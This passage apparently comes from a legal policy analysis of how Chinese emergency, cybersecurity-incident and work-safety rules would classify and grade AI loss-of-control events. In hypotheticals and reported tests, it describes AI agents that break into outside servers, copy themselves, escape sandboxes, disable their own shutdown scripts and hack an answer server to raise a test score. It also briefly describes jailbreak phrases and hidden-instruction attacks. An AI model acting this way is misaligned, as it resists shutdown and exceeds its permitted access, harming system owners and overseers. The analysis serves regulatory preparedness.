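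| Local government (Article 62) | A judgement that a major or particularly major emergency may occur | The next level of government | Immediately |
| Provider of a network product (2021 rules) | A vulnerability in that product | The industry ministry's platform | Within two days |

AI software could be a network product, but a dangerous capability is usually not a vulnerability. The 2021 rules do not define "vulnerability", but in ordinary technical usage it means a flaw that lets someone make a product do what it should not, or gain access they should not have. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes an AI agent reveal its user's passwords, that reasonably fits this meaning, and the developer can try to fix the flaw. A model that gives competent help with making a pathogen may have no such flaw, because it is answering a request as a capable model does and the danger comes from the content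 of the answer.

But if a developer has trained a model to refuse such questions and a user finds a phrase that defeats the refusal, the weakness in the safeguard looks more like a vulnerability. Blocking that phrase would not remove the model's underlying capability. A model without refusal training would have no safeguard to defeat.

A model may escape its sandbox through an unknown flaw in another provider's software. That provider must report the flaw once it learns of it. The rules only encourage outside discoverers to report, so a developer that did not supply the sandbox would have no duty under them. The platform could then receive a full report of the flaw that doesn't mention the model's escape.

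Defining "vulnerability" to include every dangerous capability could prevent Chinese evaluators from publishing risk findings or sharing them with foreign safety institutes. The 2021 rules restrict the publication of vulnerabilities before a fix is available and generally prohibit giving undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's provider. A separate duty to report dangerous capabilities could set the same two-day deadline without those restrictions.

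### Concordia AI's August 2026 finding

Concordia AI launched a risk monitor in 2025 to track models from fifteen leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Concordia AI argued that developers' own assessments lack standardisation and independent verification, and that one-off outside evaluations do not track changes over time.

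On 12 August 2026 Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of its monitor on 19 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. If the new version changed the tests or the scoring, some of the rise could be due to those changes rather than to greater risk.

The headline and opening line don't name the models or explain what the threshold marks. The threshold also has no legal force. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes Concordia AI as an independent social enterprise, and the Emergency Response Law attaches no consequence to a private group's risk score.

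On the better reading, the result fails the first statutory test, because the models did nothing on 12 August and the index that crossed the line only measures what they could already do. It probably fails the third test too, unless one of the models posed a danger that its developer could not control. A severalfold rise in an index also does not mean that serious harm has become several times more likely.

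It is harder to say whether the reporting duties applied. A general rise in risk scores is too vague to be an "abnormal situation" under Article 60. But if the tests showed that a particular Chinese model could give an untrained person a working method for a serious attack, Concordia AI would have had good reason to report that result to the authorities immediately. The developer would also have had good reason to report it, under Article 35. Publishing a summary in a newsletter would not obviously satisfy either duty, since both require a report to a government body.

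The announcement was the kind of early sign that authorities are supposed to collect under the plan. Local governments could have assessed it under Article 62 and issued a warning if it pointed to a specific and growing danger. A headline about several unnamed models would not have been enough to justify a warning. Local governments would have needed the underlying test results, but under Article 83 they can demand information only where an emergency response requires it.

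## Classifying the event as a cybersecurity incident

A runaway agent that breaks into other people's computers fits more easily under cybersecurity than under any other heading in the current texts. The national overall plan classes cybersecurity incidents as accidents and names the CAC to lead the response, and TC260 has adapted cybersecurity incident rules to AI services. The category fits less well when an AI system harms something other than a network. A dangerous capability that testers find before anyone has used it will usually fall outside the definition of a cybersecurity incident.

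### What counts as a cybersecurity incident

The CAC sent the national plan for cybersecurity incidents to governments at all levels in early January 2017 and published it on 27 June, according to *National Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan Released Publicly*, a notice from USITO, a trade group for American technology companies.

The plan defines a cybersecurity incident as an event in which human causes, software or hardware defects or faults, natural disasters or similar factors harm networks, information systems or the data in them, and negatively affect society. China University of Mining and Technology repeats this definition in its campus emergency plan, and Cangxi County in Sichuan adapted the wording for its local plan.

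This list of causes does not include an AI system that acts on its own. Suppose a company tells an agent to improve its own test score, and the agent breaks into the server that holds the answers. An engineer could call this a software defect because the product did something the company never intended. Another engineer could reply that the software ran without a fault and the model did what its training had rewarded. The definition does not specify what counts as a defect.

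This dispute probably matters little in practice. The list of causes is open-ended, and an official could also point to a human cause, since somebody gave the agent its task and its access. The CAC's later rules on incident reporting, in force since 1 November 2025, use a broader definition that adds cyberattacks and network vulnerabilities to the possible causes, in DLA Piper's (2025) translation. A company whose servers an AI agent has broken into has suffered a cyberattack, and the definition does not require the attacker to be a person.

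The harm condition is harder to meet. The Emergency Response Law covers events that cause or may cause serious harm, but both cybersecurity definitions cover only events that actually cause harm. An agent that tries a thousand stolen passwords without getting into any system may not have caused a cybersecurity incident, even if officials reasonably fear that the next password will work. Neither definition specifies how much harm is required. An agent that reads confidential files without changing them has arguably harmed the data, so that kind of break-in should count as an incident.

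A cybersecurity incident is also not necessarily an emergency. The definitions require a negative effect but not serious social harm, so a brief failure of a local website could qualify. An official dealing with a runaway agent would therefore have to decide separately whether the agent has harmed a network or its data, and whether the actual or threatened harm is serious enough for the Emergency Response Law to apply. If the event meets only the first test, the company may still have to report it under the cybersecurity rules.

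### The ten classes of incident

The 2017 plan sorted incidents by type. Cangxi's version has seven: harmful programs, network attacks, damage to information, information content, equipment failures, disasters and "other". (Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017) counted six in the national plan, probably because it left out "other".)

The current national standard for sorting incidents, *GB/T 20986-2023* ("Guidelines for category and classification of cybersecurity incidents"), has ten classes. Seven correspond to the older types under updated names, and the three new ones are improper operations, security hazards and abnormal behaviour. The last column of the table is an inference, because the standard was not written for autonomous AI.

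| Class | Typical incidents | AI event that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs (恶意程序) | Viruses, worms, ransomware | A model that spreads copies of itself between machines |
| Network attacks (网络攻击) | Exploiting software flaws, stealing credentials, overloading a service | A runaway agent that breaks into outside systems |
| Data security (数据安全) | Leaks, theft, tampering | An agent that copies or alters customer records |
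| Information content security (信息内容安全) | Spread of illegal or harmful content | A chatbot that gives users hacking instructions |
| Equipment and facility failures (设备设施故障) | Breakdowns of hardware or software | An agent that crashes the servers it runs on |
| Improper operations (违规操作) | Misuse of permissions, mistakes by staff | An agent that uses its operator's access for something outside its task |
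| Security hazards (安全隐患) | Vulnerabilities, faulty settings | A hole in the sandbox that holds a model |
| Abnormal behaviour (异常行为) | Unusual access or traffic | Unexplained connections that turn out to come from an agent |
| Force majeure (不可抗力) | Natural disasters and similar events | None |
| Other (其他) | Incidents that fit nowhere else | An agent that disables its own shutdown script |

An incident involving a runaway agent would usually count as a network attack, and also as a data security incident if the agent took data. An older Shanghai plan for network and information security incidents classifies attacks through backdoors and software vulnerabilities as network attacks, and worms as harmful programs.

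A self-copying model resembles a worm, so "malicious programs" is the natural class once it spreads to machines without their owners' consent. The match is imperfect because a worm's author normally writes it to spread, while a model may copy itself as a means to some other goal. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for such copying in two situations, when a system came under sudden heavy load and when a model's operating resources were cut. Concordia AI reported that more than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

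The classification also depends on where the model copies itself. To copy itself onto strangers' servers, a model must first break into them, so the event could be both a network attack and a malicious program incident. A model that starts extra copies on its developer's own cloud account has not attacked anyone, and there may be no incident unless the copies use so much computing power that other services fail. An official could then call the event an equipment failure or an improper operation.

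The "improper operations" class seems to fit agents that misuse access they legitimately hold, although its examples are things that people do at work. An official who applied it to an agent would in effect be attributing the agent's conduct to whoever deployed it. That makes sense if an employee gave the agent far too much access, but less so if the agent found a way around sensible limits.

The discovery of a dangerous capability is the hardest event to classify. The closest class is "security hazards", which covers weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as a flaw in a model's sandbox. But a model's ability to write attack code or help someone make a pathogen is usually not such a weakness, which is also why it falls outside the 2021 vulnerability rules.

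If a public model gives users dangerous instructions, the event could count as a content security incident. TC260's guide for AI services lists "sharing cyberattack, hacking, or data theft techniques" as an example of one, according to Concordia AI. The same model could therefore fall outside the scheme until users, and not just its testers, have seen the answers. Cangxi's plan assigns content incidents to a separate special plan. Officials might then concentrate on removing the text, as they would with a rumour, and pay less attention to the model that can produce it again.

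An event that fits no other category counts as "other" only if it meets the definition of an incident. A laboratory finding that has harmed no network does not. An agent that alters its own shutdown script and keeps running on its operator's computers is a better candidate, because it has interfered with a system against the owner's wishes without an outside attack, ordinary malware or a normal breakdown.

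Microsoft, writing about AI incident response in general, warns that if a classification system lacks suitable categories, incidents will default to "other" and information will be lost. If agents at ten Chinese companies resisted shutdown, and the companies reported the cases variously as equipment failures, improper operations and "other", the CAC would have difficulty seeing that the cases had anything in common.

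### TC260's guide for AI services

TC260 has applied this scheme to AI in advisory practice guidelines on emergency response for generative AI services, which produce text, images, code and similar content. The guidelines are dated 15 September 2025, according to China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025), and TC260 released them a week later.

TC260's guide seems to adopt all ten incident classes in *GB/T 20986-2023* but give most of its attention to three. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten types, as do Zhang and colleagues, who trace them to the standard. Concordia AI describes three: content security, data security and cyberattacks. Both counts fit Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), which names the same three types "among others" and explains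 that TC260 followed section 5.1 of the standard.

The guide grades incidents in four levels, with the same names as the levels for emergencies. Three factors determine the level:

- the importance of the affected AI services and data
- the seriousness of the business losses
- the degree of social harm

Concordia AI gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of a particularly major incident, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of a major one. The two lower levels are relatively large and ordinary incidents. The consultation draft of December 2024 came closer to frontier risks at the top level. According to Werner (2024), *China’s New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*, an incident with a manipulated model could reach the highest level under that draft. That example still involves somebody tampering with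 a model, not a model acting on its own.

None of the three factors measures whether anyone can stop the system. If two agents had caused equal losses so far, they would receive the same level even if engineers had shut down the first and the second was still moving to new machines. An official could cite social harm to give the second a higher level, but only by counting harm that has not happened yet.

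Concordia AI mainly criticizes the guide for dealing with known and near-term risks. It found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks, but none to loss of control or to other kinds of dangerous misuse. The title of Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) gives a similar impression, although Trivium also noted that the guide addresses AI-generated misinformation and cyberattacks.

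The criticism is fair, but a runaway agent would still fall into a class despite the omission, because TC260 borrowed its classes from a general standard. The larger problem is that two of the containment measures Concordia AI describes, suspending the service and retraining the model, would help with a chatbot that gives dangerous answers but would not stop a copy of a model already running on somebody else's server.

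Other parts of the guide would still be useful in such a case. Under the guide, providers should set up incident response teams, hold drills, and monitor system traffic and a model's inputs, outputs and parameters. Traffic monitoring might reveal an agent connecting to a machine it has no reason to contact. Concordia AI expects the procedures to build capacity that could later apply to frontier risks. That seems reasonable for detection and communication, but less so for recovering an escaped model.

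China has taken similar work to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In August 2026, the industry ministry and other Chinese bodies submitted ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026), which drafts guidelines for managing security incidents in generative AI services. Judging by its title, the draft covers only services, as TC260's guide does.

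### Reporting deadlines

The strongest practical argument for classifying the event as a cybersecurity incident is faster reporting. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which the CAC issued on 11 September 2025, set deadlines in hours, whereas the Emergency Response Law generally requires only prompt or immediate reports. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) traces the underlying duties to earlier laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

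The measures apply to "network operators" that build or run networks in China, or provide services through them. China Law Library's translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, defines network operators as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. This definition is broad enough to cover an AI company, a hospital or a factory with its own network. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) notes that the measures also cover foreign companies that operate networks in China.

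Operators must report incidents of the relatively large grade and above. (China Law Library translates the top three grades as "major", "critical" and "significantly critical", so its "major" is "relatively large" here.) The deadline depends on the type of operator, according to the CAC's published answers to reporters. Critical information infrastructure means networks and systems, such as those of power companies and banks, whose failure could seriously harm the country or the public.

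| Network affected | First report goes to | Deadline | If the incident is major or particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | The authority that oversees its protection, and the police | 1 hour | That authority tells the CAC and MPS within 30 minutes |
| Central Party and state departments and units directly under them | The department's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
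| All others | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | The provincial office tells the CAC within 1 hour |

These are maximum times. Operators must also follow any reporting rules for their industry and report suspected crimes to the police. So the police would often learn of a break-in by an AI agent even if nobody has classified it as a social security incident.

The first report can be short, but it must identify the organisation and the affected systems, and give the incident's time, place, type and impact, and the operator's response so far. If the operator does not yet know the cause or how the incident is likely to develop, it can add this information within 24 hours. The operator must report significant new information immediately and send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

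The allowance for missing information suits AI incidents, because an operator may know that an agent has reached an outside server long before it understands why. The operator would still have to explain the agent's behaviour eventually, because the full report must cover causes, harm, responsibility and corrective action.

The measures encourage, but do not require, anyone else who notices a reportable incident to report it through the 12387 hotline or connected channels. An independent evaluator could use the hotline if a model under test attacked an outside system, although the evaluator's general duty under Article 60 of the Emergency Response Law might also apply.

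### Numerical thresholds

An annex to the measures sets the thresholds for each grade. The CAC's answers describe the annex as a limited list of quantitative indicators that follows *GB/T 20986-2023*. The table uses figures from the annex's December 2023 consultation draft. Morgan Lewis confirms that the final version kept one million people as the threshold for a relatively large leak of personal information, but a company should check the other figures against the final annex before relying on them.

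| Harm | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information leaked | Over 1 million people | Over 10 million | Over 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | Over 5 million yuan | Over 20 million | Over 100 million |
| Critical infrastructure stops entirely | Over 30 minutes | Over 2 hours | Over 6 hours |
| Main functions of critical infrastructure stop | Over 2 hours | Over 6 hours | Over 24 hours |
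| Disruption of water, power, gas, heating or travel | Over 100,000 people | Over 1 million | Over 10 million |

Reaching one threshold is normally enough. The draft also has criteria for government and news websites. For example, an incident is particularly major if attackers alter the site of a government body or a large platform and people share the illegal content more than 100,000 times on social media. An incident that reaches none of the thresholds is ordinary, and the measures do not require the operator to report it.

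The outage thresholds can delay a decision. If an agent shuts down a bank's entire payment system, the event reaches the "relatively large" grade on that criterion only after 30 minutes, and officials may have to guess how long the outage will last. If an agent leaks data, the company may need to search its logs for days to count the people affected.

The draft also contains a catch-all for incidents that pose a particularly serious threat to, and have a particularly serious effect on, national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. An official could use this for a fast-spreading AI agent that had not yet reached any numerical threshold. But applying the catch-all requires judgement about an unfamiliar technology in the first hours of an incident, and a company that wants to avoid reporting can point out that the incident has not reached any of the clear numerical thresholds.

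### One break-in with four outcomes

Suppose an AI company in Shanghai loses control of an agent, which uses stolen passwords to enter a retailer's servers in the same city. The retailer confirms the break-in at 10:00 and estimates its direct losses at 3 million yuan. The retailer does not run critical information infrastructure.

If the agent copied the records of 1.4 million customers, the data leak alone makes the incident "relatively large", even though the losses are below the 5-million-yuan threshold. The table compares this outcome with three others, using the draft thresholds and assuming that everyone takes the maximum time.

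| What the agent did | Grade | Victim's deadline | CAC informed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied records of 1.4 million customers | Relatively large | 14:00 | No fixed time |
| Copied records of 12 million customers | Major | 14:00 | 15:00 |
| Entered a power company instead and cut electricity to 1.2 million people | Major | 11:00 | 11:30 |
| Copied itself to 40 servers, took no data and caused 200,000 yuan of losses | Ordinary | None under the measures | No fixed time |

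The system can inform the CAC and the MPS within an hour and a half, as in the power company's case. News of the retailer's larger leak could take five hours to reach the CAC. An AI agent that doubled its number of copies every hour would go from one copy to 32 before the CAC had to be told.

The last outcome is the most troubling for loss of control, because nobody knows whether the agent will stop at 40 servers, yet it has the lowest grade and no reporting deadline. The national overall plan's rule on reporting events that may escalate partly fills this gap, but it helps only if someone recognises the danger, and the cybersecurity thresholds give the company no reason to look for it.

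The retailer clearly must report the incident, because it harmed the retailer's network, but the measures do not explain whether the AI company must also report damage that its agent caused on another operator's network. The AI company would have its own duty to report if the agent had also harmed the company's own systems seriously enough. Otherwise, the general duties in the Emergency Response Law are a firmer basis for requiring it to report.

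The answer would be clearer if the retailer had hired the AI company to maintain its systems. Operators must require their security and maintenance suppliers, by contract, to tell them about incidents and help report them. An AI company that supplied an agent for such work would then have to notify the retailer, which would report to the authorities.

The penalties give both companies some incentive to report openly. An operator that reports late, omits incidents or conceals them faces heavier punishment if serious harm results. One that took reasonable precautions, reduced the harm and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. This offers some reassurance to a developer that fears the consequences of admitting an escape, though the leniency is discretionary.

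### The CAC and its technical teams

If the event is classified as a cybersecurity incident, the CAC leads the response, with provincial cyberspace offices below it. The industry ministry also has a role when public telecommunications networks are involved. CMS's *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents* describes a response office led jointly by the CAC and the ministry. The ministry's November 2017 plan made this office responsible for coordinating other departments and local authorities.

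These bodies already have people who respond to intrusions. The city of Guangyuan, whose territory includes Cangxi, has a cybersecurity plan that covers technical support teams, expert teams and intelligence work, and sets out colour-coded warnings and three levels of response. A technical team could respond to a runaway agent much as it would to a human intruder, by tracing its connections, cancelling the credentials it is using, isolating infected machines and preserving logs.

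CNCERT, the national technical response centre, runs the website and several other channels for 12387 reports, and published the earlier versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework jointly with TC260, as Zhang and colleagues note. The organisation that receives a report about a runaway agent should therefore be somewhat familiar with loss-of-control risks, even though the reporting thresholds do not mention them.

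Classifying the event as a cybersecurity incident gives officials less power over networks than the name suggests. Under the Cybersecurity Law, they can temporarily restrict communications across an area only when responding to a major social security incident. If a cyber incident causes another emergency or a work-safety accident, the same law requires them to follow the statutes on those events.

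### Harm that the thresholds do not count

The thresholds measure outages, leaked data, financial losses and disruption to daily life. These measures suit ordinary cyber incidents, and a runaway agent may well cause all of these harms. But the thresholds do not measure how many copies of a model exist, what it can do or whether anyone knows how to stop it. An incident that has caused little damage will therefore look small even if the agent is very capable.

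Physical harm is also hard to grade. An AI agent that opens a valve at a chemical plant has interfered with a control system, so the event meets the definition of a cybersecurity incident. But the draft's numerical criteria for a particularly major incident do not count deaths or injuries. If opening the valve caused an explosion that killed thirty people, but the plant's network was working again within minutes, the cybersecurity grade could badly understate the disaster unless officials relied on the catch-all.

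The guide is harder to apply to laboratories. TC260 wrote it for providers of generative AI services, and a laboratory that tests a model internally may have no users and offer no service. Chinese legal and industry experts writing in *Science* in 2025 described Chinese AI regulation as focused on service providers, with exemptions for scientific research and open-source release, according to a summary by Concordia AI. That leaves a gap in internal testing, where TC260 itself sees part of the danger, since the escapes it described in 2026 began in isolated test environments.

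The reporting measures apply to such a laboratory because it owns or manages a network. They would require a report if an internal model leaked the data of more than a million people or caused a large enough loss. But a model that escaped its sandbox and ran for a few hours on the laboratory's own servers would probably not meet any reporting threshold. The laboratory could repair its systems and continue the experiment without the provincial cyberspace office learning of the escape through the cybersecurity reporting system.

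The same limit applies to discoveries of dangerous capabilities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's replication tests would not have been a reportable incident, because they leaked no data and interrupted no public service. The CAC would still have good reason to want the results, since most of the models tested tended to copy themselves, which is relevant to cybersecurity.

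## Classifying the event as a work-safety accident

Chinese accident law fits an AI failure that kills or injures people through a machine, such as a factory robot, but fits a runaway agent less well. If an agent spreads through computer networks without hurting anyone, the event may still count as a work-safety accident, but it will usually get the lowest grade. Classifying the event this way mainly leads to a formal inquiry, which must establish a cause and name those responsible.

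### What counts as an accident

The two main texts are the Work Safety Law (*中华人民共和国安全生产法*), in the version the National People's Congress Standing Committee adopted in June 2021, and the State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007). The law uses the word "accident" without defining it. The regulation covers work-safety accidents that happen during production or business and cause death, injury or direct economic loss.

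A work-safety accident therefore requires actual harm, as a cybersecurity incident does. It would not be an accident if engineers stopped an escaped agent before it cost anyone money, or if testers discovered that a model can help someone make a pathogen. The harm can be to outsiders, though, because Article 116 of the law makes companies pay for damage to other people's property. If an agent ruined a stranger's database, that could in principle be an accident for which its developer is liable.

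The regulation excludes environmental pollution, nuclear facilities, and defence research and production. The last exclusion would probably cover an AI system that a contractor was building for the military.

### Whether the law covers AI developers

The law applies to "production and business units" (生产经营单位), which are organisations engaged in production or business in China. A Chinese company that sells access to a model clearly qualifies. A state research institute may not, but Article 44 of the regulation requires officials to handle accidents at public institutions similarly. A foreign laboratory with no business in China is not covered, even if its agent damages Chinese computers.

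The law does not mention AI, but it does mention new industries. Addressing them was one purpose of the 2021 amendment, according to Xinhua's *China increases penalties for workplace safety violations in new law amendment* (2021). Companies in "emerging industries" such as the platform economy must make every staff member responsible for safety in their own job. Where it is unclear which department supervises an emerging industry, Article 10 lets local governments choose the one whose work is closest, so two cities could put their AI developers under different departments.

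It is harder to decide whether a loss-of-control event occurs "in production". If a logistics company uses an agent to run its warehouse and the agent starts sending forklifts into the wrong aisles, the event plainly occurs in production. The classification is less clear if an agent escapes during a developer's internal test, since the developer was doing research and had nothing on sale yet.

A shipyard case suggests that an accident during testing can count as a work-safety accident. In June 2024, a vessel tilted during a test at a yard in Guangzhou, river water entered the pump room, and three workers drowned. Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州南沙文冲船舶修造有限公司“6·27”较大淹溺事故调查报告* calls this a work-safety accident. An AI model being tested before release is also an unfinished product, so an official could reasonably treat the test as part of the developer's business. The comparison is weaker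 for basic research that isn't aimed at a product.

### Grades and reporting

The 2007 regulation grades accidents by deaths, serious injuries and direct losses. Reaching any one threshold is enough.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million yuan |
| Relatively large | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million |
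| Major | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million |
| Particularly major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more |

Staff at the scene must tell the head of their organisation immediately. The head then has one hour to report to the county's work-safety authority and any other department that supervises the business. Each level of government has up to two hours to pass the report up. News of a major accident could therefore take seven hours to pass from a company through the county, city and province to the national authorities, although departments can skip levels when necessary. Under the cybersecurity rules, news of a major incident on an ordinary company's network would reach the CAC within five hours.

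Accident law has one advantage over the cybersecurity rules because it requires companies to report accidents of any grade. If the self-copying agent on 40 servers counts as a work-safety accident, the company must report it within an hour. But officials only have to pass reports of ordinary accidents up to the city level, so the national authorities might still not hear of the escape.

### Why an escape without casualties scores low

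In July 2024 an empty train derailed on Beijing's Changping metro line at 5:12 in the morning. Nobody was hurt and the direct loss was about 31,000 yuan, but the derailment stopped service on one section for about five hours and affected some 22,000 passenger trips. The city graded the accident as ordinary, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *地铁昌平线“7·25”列车脱轨事故调查报告*. The grade reflects only the harm that occurred, although a derailment with passengers on board could have been far worse.

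An AI event would get the same treatment. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Event | Deaths | Direct loss | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copies itself to 40 servers, and nobody knows how to stop it | 0 | 200,000 yuan | Ordinary |
| Agent copies the records of 12 million customers | 0 | 3 million yuan | Ordinary |
| Agent corrupts a bank's ledgers | 0 | 60 million yuan | Major |
| Faulty control software makes a warehouse robot crush three workers | 3 | 2 million yuan | Relatively large |
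| Agent opens a valve at a chemical plant and causes an explosion | 30 | 40 million yuan | Particularly major |

The robot receives a higher grade than the self-copying agent, even though the robot stopped being dangerous once it stopped moving. The agent's direct loss would have to be fifty times as large to raise its grade by one level. The data leak also ranks as ordinary when classified as an accident, though it would be a major cybersecurity incident under the draft thresholds. The chemical plant event ranks higher as an accident than as a cybersecurity incident, because its thirty deaths count toward the accident grade but not the cybersecurity grade.

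The regulation does not define "direct economic loss". If thousands of companies had to search their systems for copies of an agent, it would matter a great deal whether the cost of that work counted as direct loss.

A low grade also affects who investigates. If an ordinary accident causes no casualties, the county government can let the company run the investigation, so a developer could end up investigating its own agent's escape. Higher levels of government can take over when they think it necessary, and Article 44 lets them order an investigation of an accident that hurt nobody but had a very bad effect on society. Officials could use these powers to investigate a dangerous escape properly, but only if they recognised the danger.

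Most of these problems do not arise when a robot or vehicle injures someone, because the injury happens in an identifiable place. But special rules on road traffic, railways, shipping and aviation take precedence over the Work Safety Law. A driverless truck running over a miner in a quarry is a straightforward work-safety case, but if the same truck hit a pedestrian on a public road, officials would look to traffic law first.

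### The inquiry

The Emergency Response Law requires an inquiry after any emergency. Accident law specifies who conducts it and when it must finish. County governments investigate ordinary accidents, city governments relatively large ones, and provincial governments major ones. The State Council, or a department it authorises, investigates particularly major ones.

The team includes people from the government concerned, the work-safety authority, other supervising departments, the supervision authorities, the police and the trade union. It must invite the procuratorate, which prosecutes crimes, to take part, and it can hire experts. No member may have a direct interest in the accident. In the shipyard case, the city's emergency bureau led a team that included the industry bureau, the police and the maritime authority, while the Party's discipline inspectors separately examined officials'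 conduct.

The list does not mention the CAC. A city investigating an AI agent could add its cyberspace office to the team or bring in engineers as experts, but it could also staff the inquiry mainly with people who know machinery and chemicals.

The investigation team can demand documents from anyone involved. For an AI developer, these would include training records, test results and the agent's logs. The company's managers must stay at their posts to answer questions. If the team finds signs of a crime, it hands the evidence to the judicial authorities.

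The team has 60 days from the accident to submit its report, and the government in charge can extend this by up to 60 more. Approval takes up to 15 days, or up to 60 with an extension if the accident was particularly major. Time spent on technical analysis by outside institutions does not count, which could matter a lot because working out why a model acted as it did may take longer than finding a physical fault such as a broken weld.

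Article 86 of the law requires the report to be published. Within a year of approving it, the authorities must check whether the company has fixed the problems and publish the result. MEM promised in February 2026 that full reports would be public and forbade officials to take them down a few days after publishing them, according to GMT8 Press' *Strictly prohibit the public release of production safety accident investigation reports* (2026). (The headline reverses the meaning.) The 2007 regulation exempts information that must by law be kept secret, and officials could easily use this exemption to withhold details of how an AI system broke into a network.

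### Fines and bans

If the inquiry holds the company responsible, the accident's grade determines the company's fine. The head of the company pays a separate fine if their failure to carry out safety duties led to the accident.

| Grade | Fine for the company | Fine for its head, as a share of last year's income |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300,000 to 1 million yuan | 40% |
| Relatively large | 1 million to 2 million | 60% |
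| Major | 2 million to 10 million | 80% |
| Particularly major | 10 million to 20 million | 100% |

These figures come from the 2021 law and replace lower ones in the 2007 regulation. In especially serious cases with an especially bad effect, MEM and its local counterparts can multiply the company's fine by two to five. The maximum is therefore 100 million yuan, a hundred times the highest fine for ignoring a known danger under the Emergency Response Law. For an ordinary accident, the category that would cover most incidents involving runaway agents, the maximum is 5 million yuan.

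Officials have some room to adjust a fine within these limits. MEM's Order No. 18, in force since February 2026, requires them to match a penalty to the facts, nature, circumstances and social harm of the violation, so they could fine the developer of a fast-spreading agent near the top of the "ordinary" range.

The personal penalties may deter executives more. A company head who hides an accident, lies about it or reports it late faces demotion or dismissal and a fine of 60% to 100% of a year's income. A head who is dismissed or receives a criminal sentence for failing in safety duties cannot run any company for five years, and one who is responsible for a major or particularly major accident is banned for life from running a company in the same industry.

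If an inquiry finds a "responsibility accident" (责任事故), Article 87 requires it to examine the departments that approved or supervised the business. Officials who had cleared an AI service for release might therefore prefer a different classification.

### What two disaster findings did to blame

The cruise ship Eastern Star capsized on the Yangtze on the night of 1 June 2015, and 442 of the 454 people on board died. According to a Xinhua report that December, the State Council's investigators called it a "particularly major catastrophic event" (特别重大灾难性事件) caused by a rare storm. The phrase includes neither "natural disaster" nor "work-safety responsibility accident".

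The investigators had solid evidence for blaming the weather. They reconstructed the last minutes from radar data, wind-tunnel tests and ship simulations, and calculated that the wind had pushed the ship over with more than twice the force it could withstand. The ship had met the applicable stability standard, although successive alterations had reduced its margin.

But they also found plenty of human fault. The captain had underestimated the danger and responded badly. The company had altered the ballast tanks without applying for an inspection and had falsified its training assessments. Two other ships caught in the same storm stayed afloat because they could withstand much stronger wind. A Chinese case study by Huang, Duan and colleagues (2019) lists the storm, the ship's weak resistance to wind and the captain's response together as direct causes. That reading would have more easily supported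 a finding of responsibility.

Although the investigators blamed the storm, they recommended discipline for 43 people, 36 of them from government and Party bodies, and told Chongqing to suspend the company's operations. They also proposed cancelling the captain's licence and, as Reuters' *China Blames Weather for Cruise Ship Disaster as Charges Loom* (2015) reported, investigating him for possible crimes. The classification seems to have affected the timetable. The inquiry took six months, and one of its experts explained that China had no time limit for investigating this type of event.

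Ten weeks after the sinking, a warehouse full of dangerous goods exploded in the port of Tianjin. No storm contributed to this disaster, and the State Council's investigators called it a particularly major work-safety responsibility accident, according to Xinhua's *Report on the Special Major Fire and Explosion Accident*.

The investigation of the July 2021 floods in Zhengzhou combined the two approaches. In January 2022, the State Council announced that investigators had called the whole event an "extraordinarily serious natural disaster" but faulted the city's Party committee and government for a weak sense of risk. Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds* says that officials' errors led directly to deaths, many of them preventable. The investigation treated the deaths of passengers on the city's metro as a matter of responsibility, even though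 it classified the whole event as a natural disaster.

The Zhengzhou metro deaths could also have been classified as an accident in their own right. *A CAST-Based Analysis of the Metro Accident* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) analyses them that way. Ten days after the Zhengzhou flood, heavy rain broke a retaining wall at an unfinished metro entrance in Guangzhou, which flooded the station and closed six stations for seven hours. The city's investigators called it a work-safety responsibility accident "triggered" by rain (Guangzhou Municipal Government, *广州地铁二十一号线神舟路站“7·30”在建出入口挡水墙倒塌致地铁进水一般事故调查报告*). Scale is the most likely reason for the difference, since the rain in Zhengzhou caused floods and landslides across a whole region, while in Guangzhou one wall failed.

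The Guangzhou inquiry also shows the normal pace of the accident procedure. The city approved the report 40 days after the flood and set up a team the following July to check the repairs, according to the Guangzhou Work Safety Committee Office's *广州地铁二十一号线神舟路站“7·30”在建出入口挡水墙倒塌一般事故防范和整改措施落实情况评估报告*.

An AI failure would have no natural cause like the storm that hit the Eastern Star. The closest equivalent would be for a developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did. This is a weaker defence than bad weather, because the developer built the model and chose what access to give it. But the Eastern Star investigators could compare the ship with a stability standard, and there may be no equivalent for an AI agent. TC260's safety framework is not binding, so it would be hard for a developer to prove that it had done enough or for investigators to prove that it had broken a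 rule.

### The Chernobyl comparison

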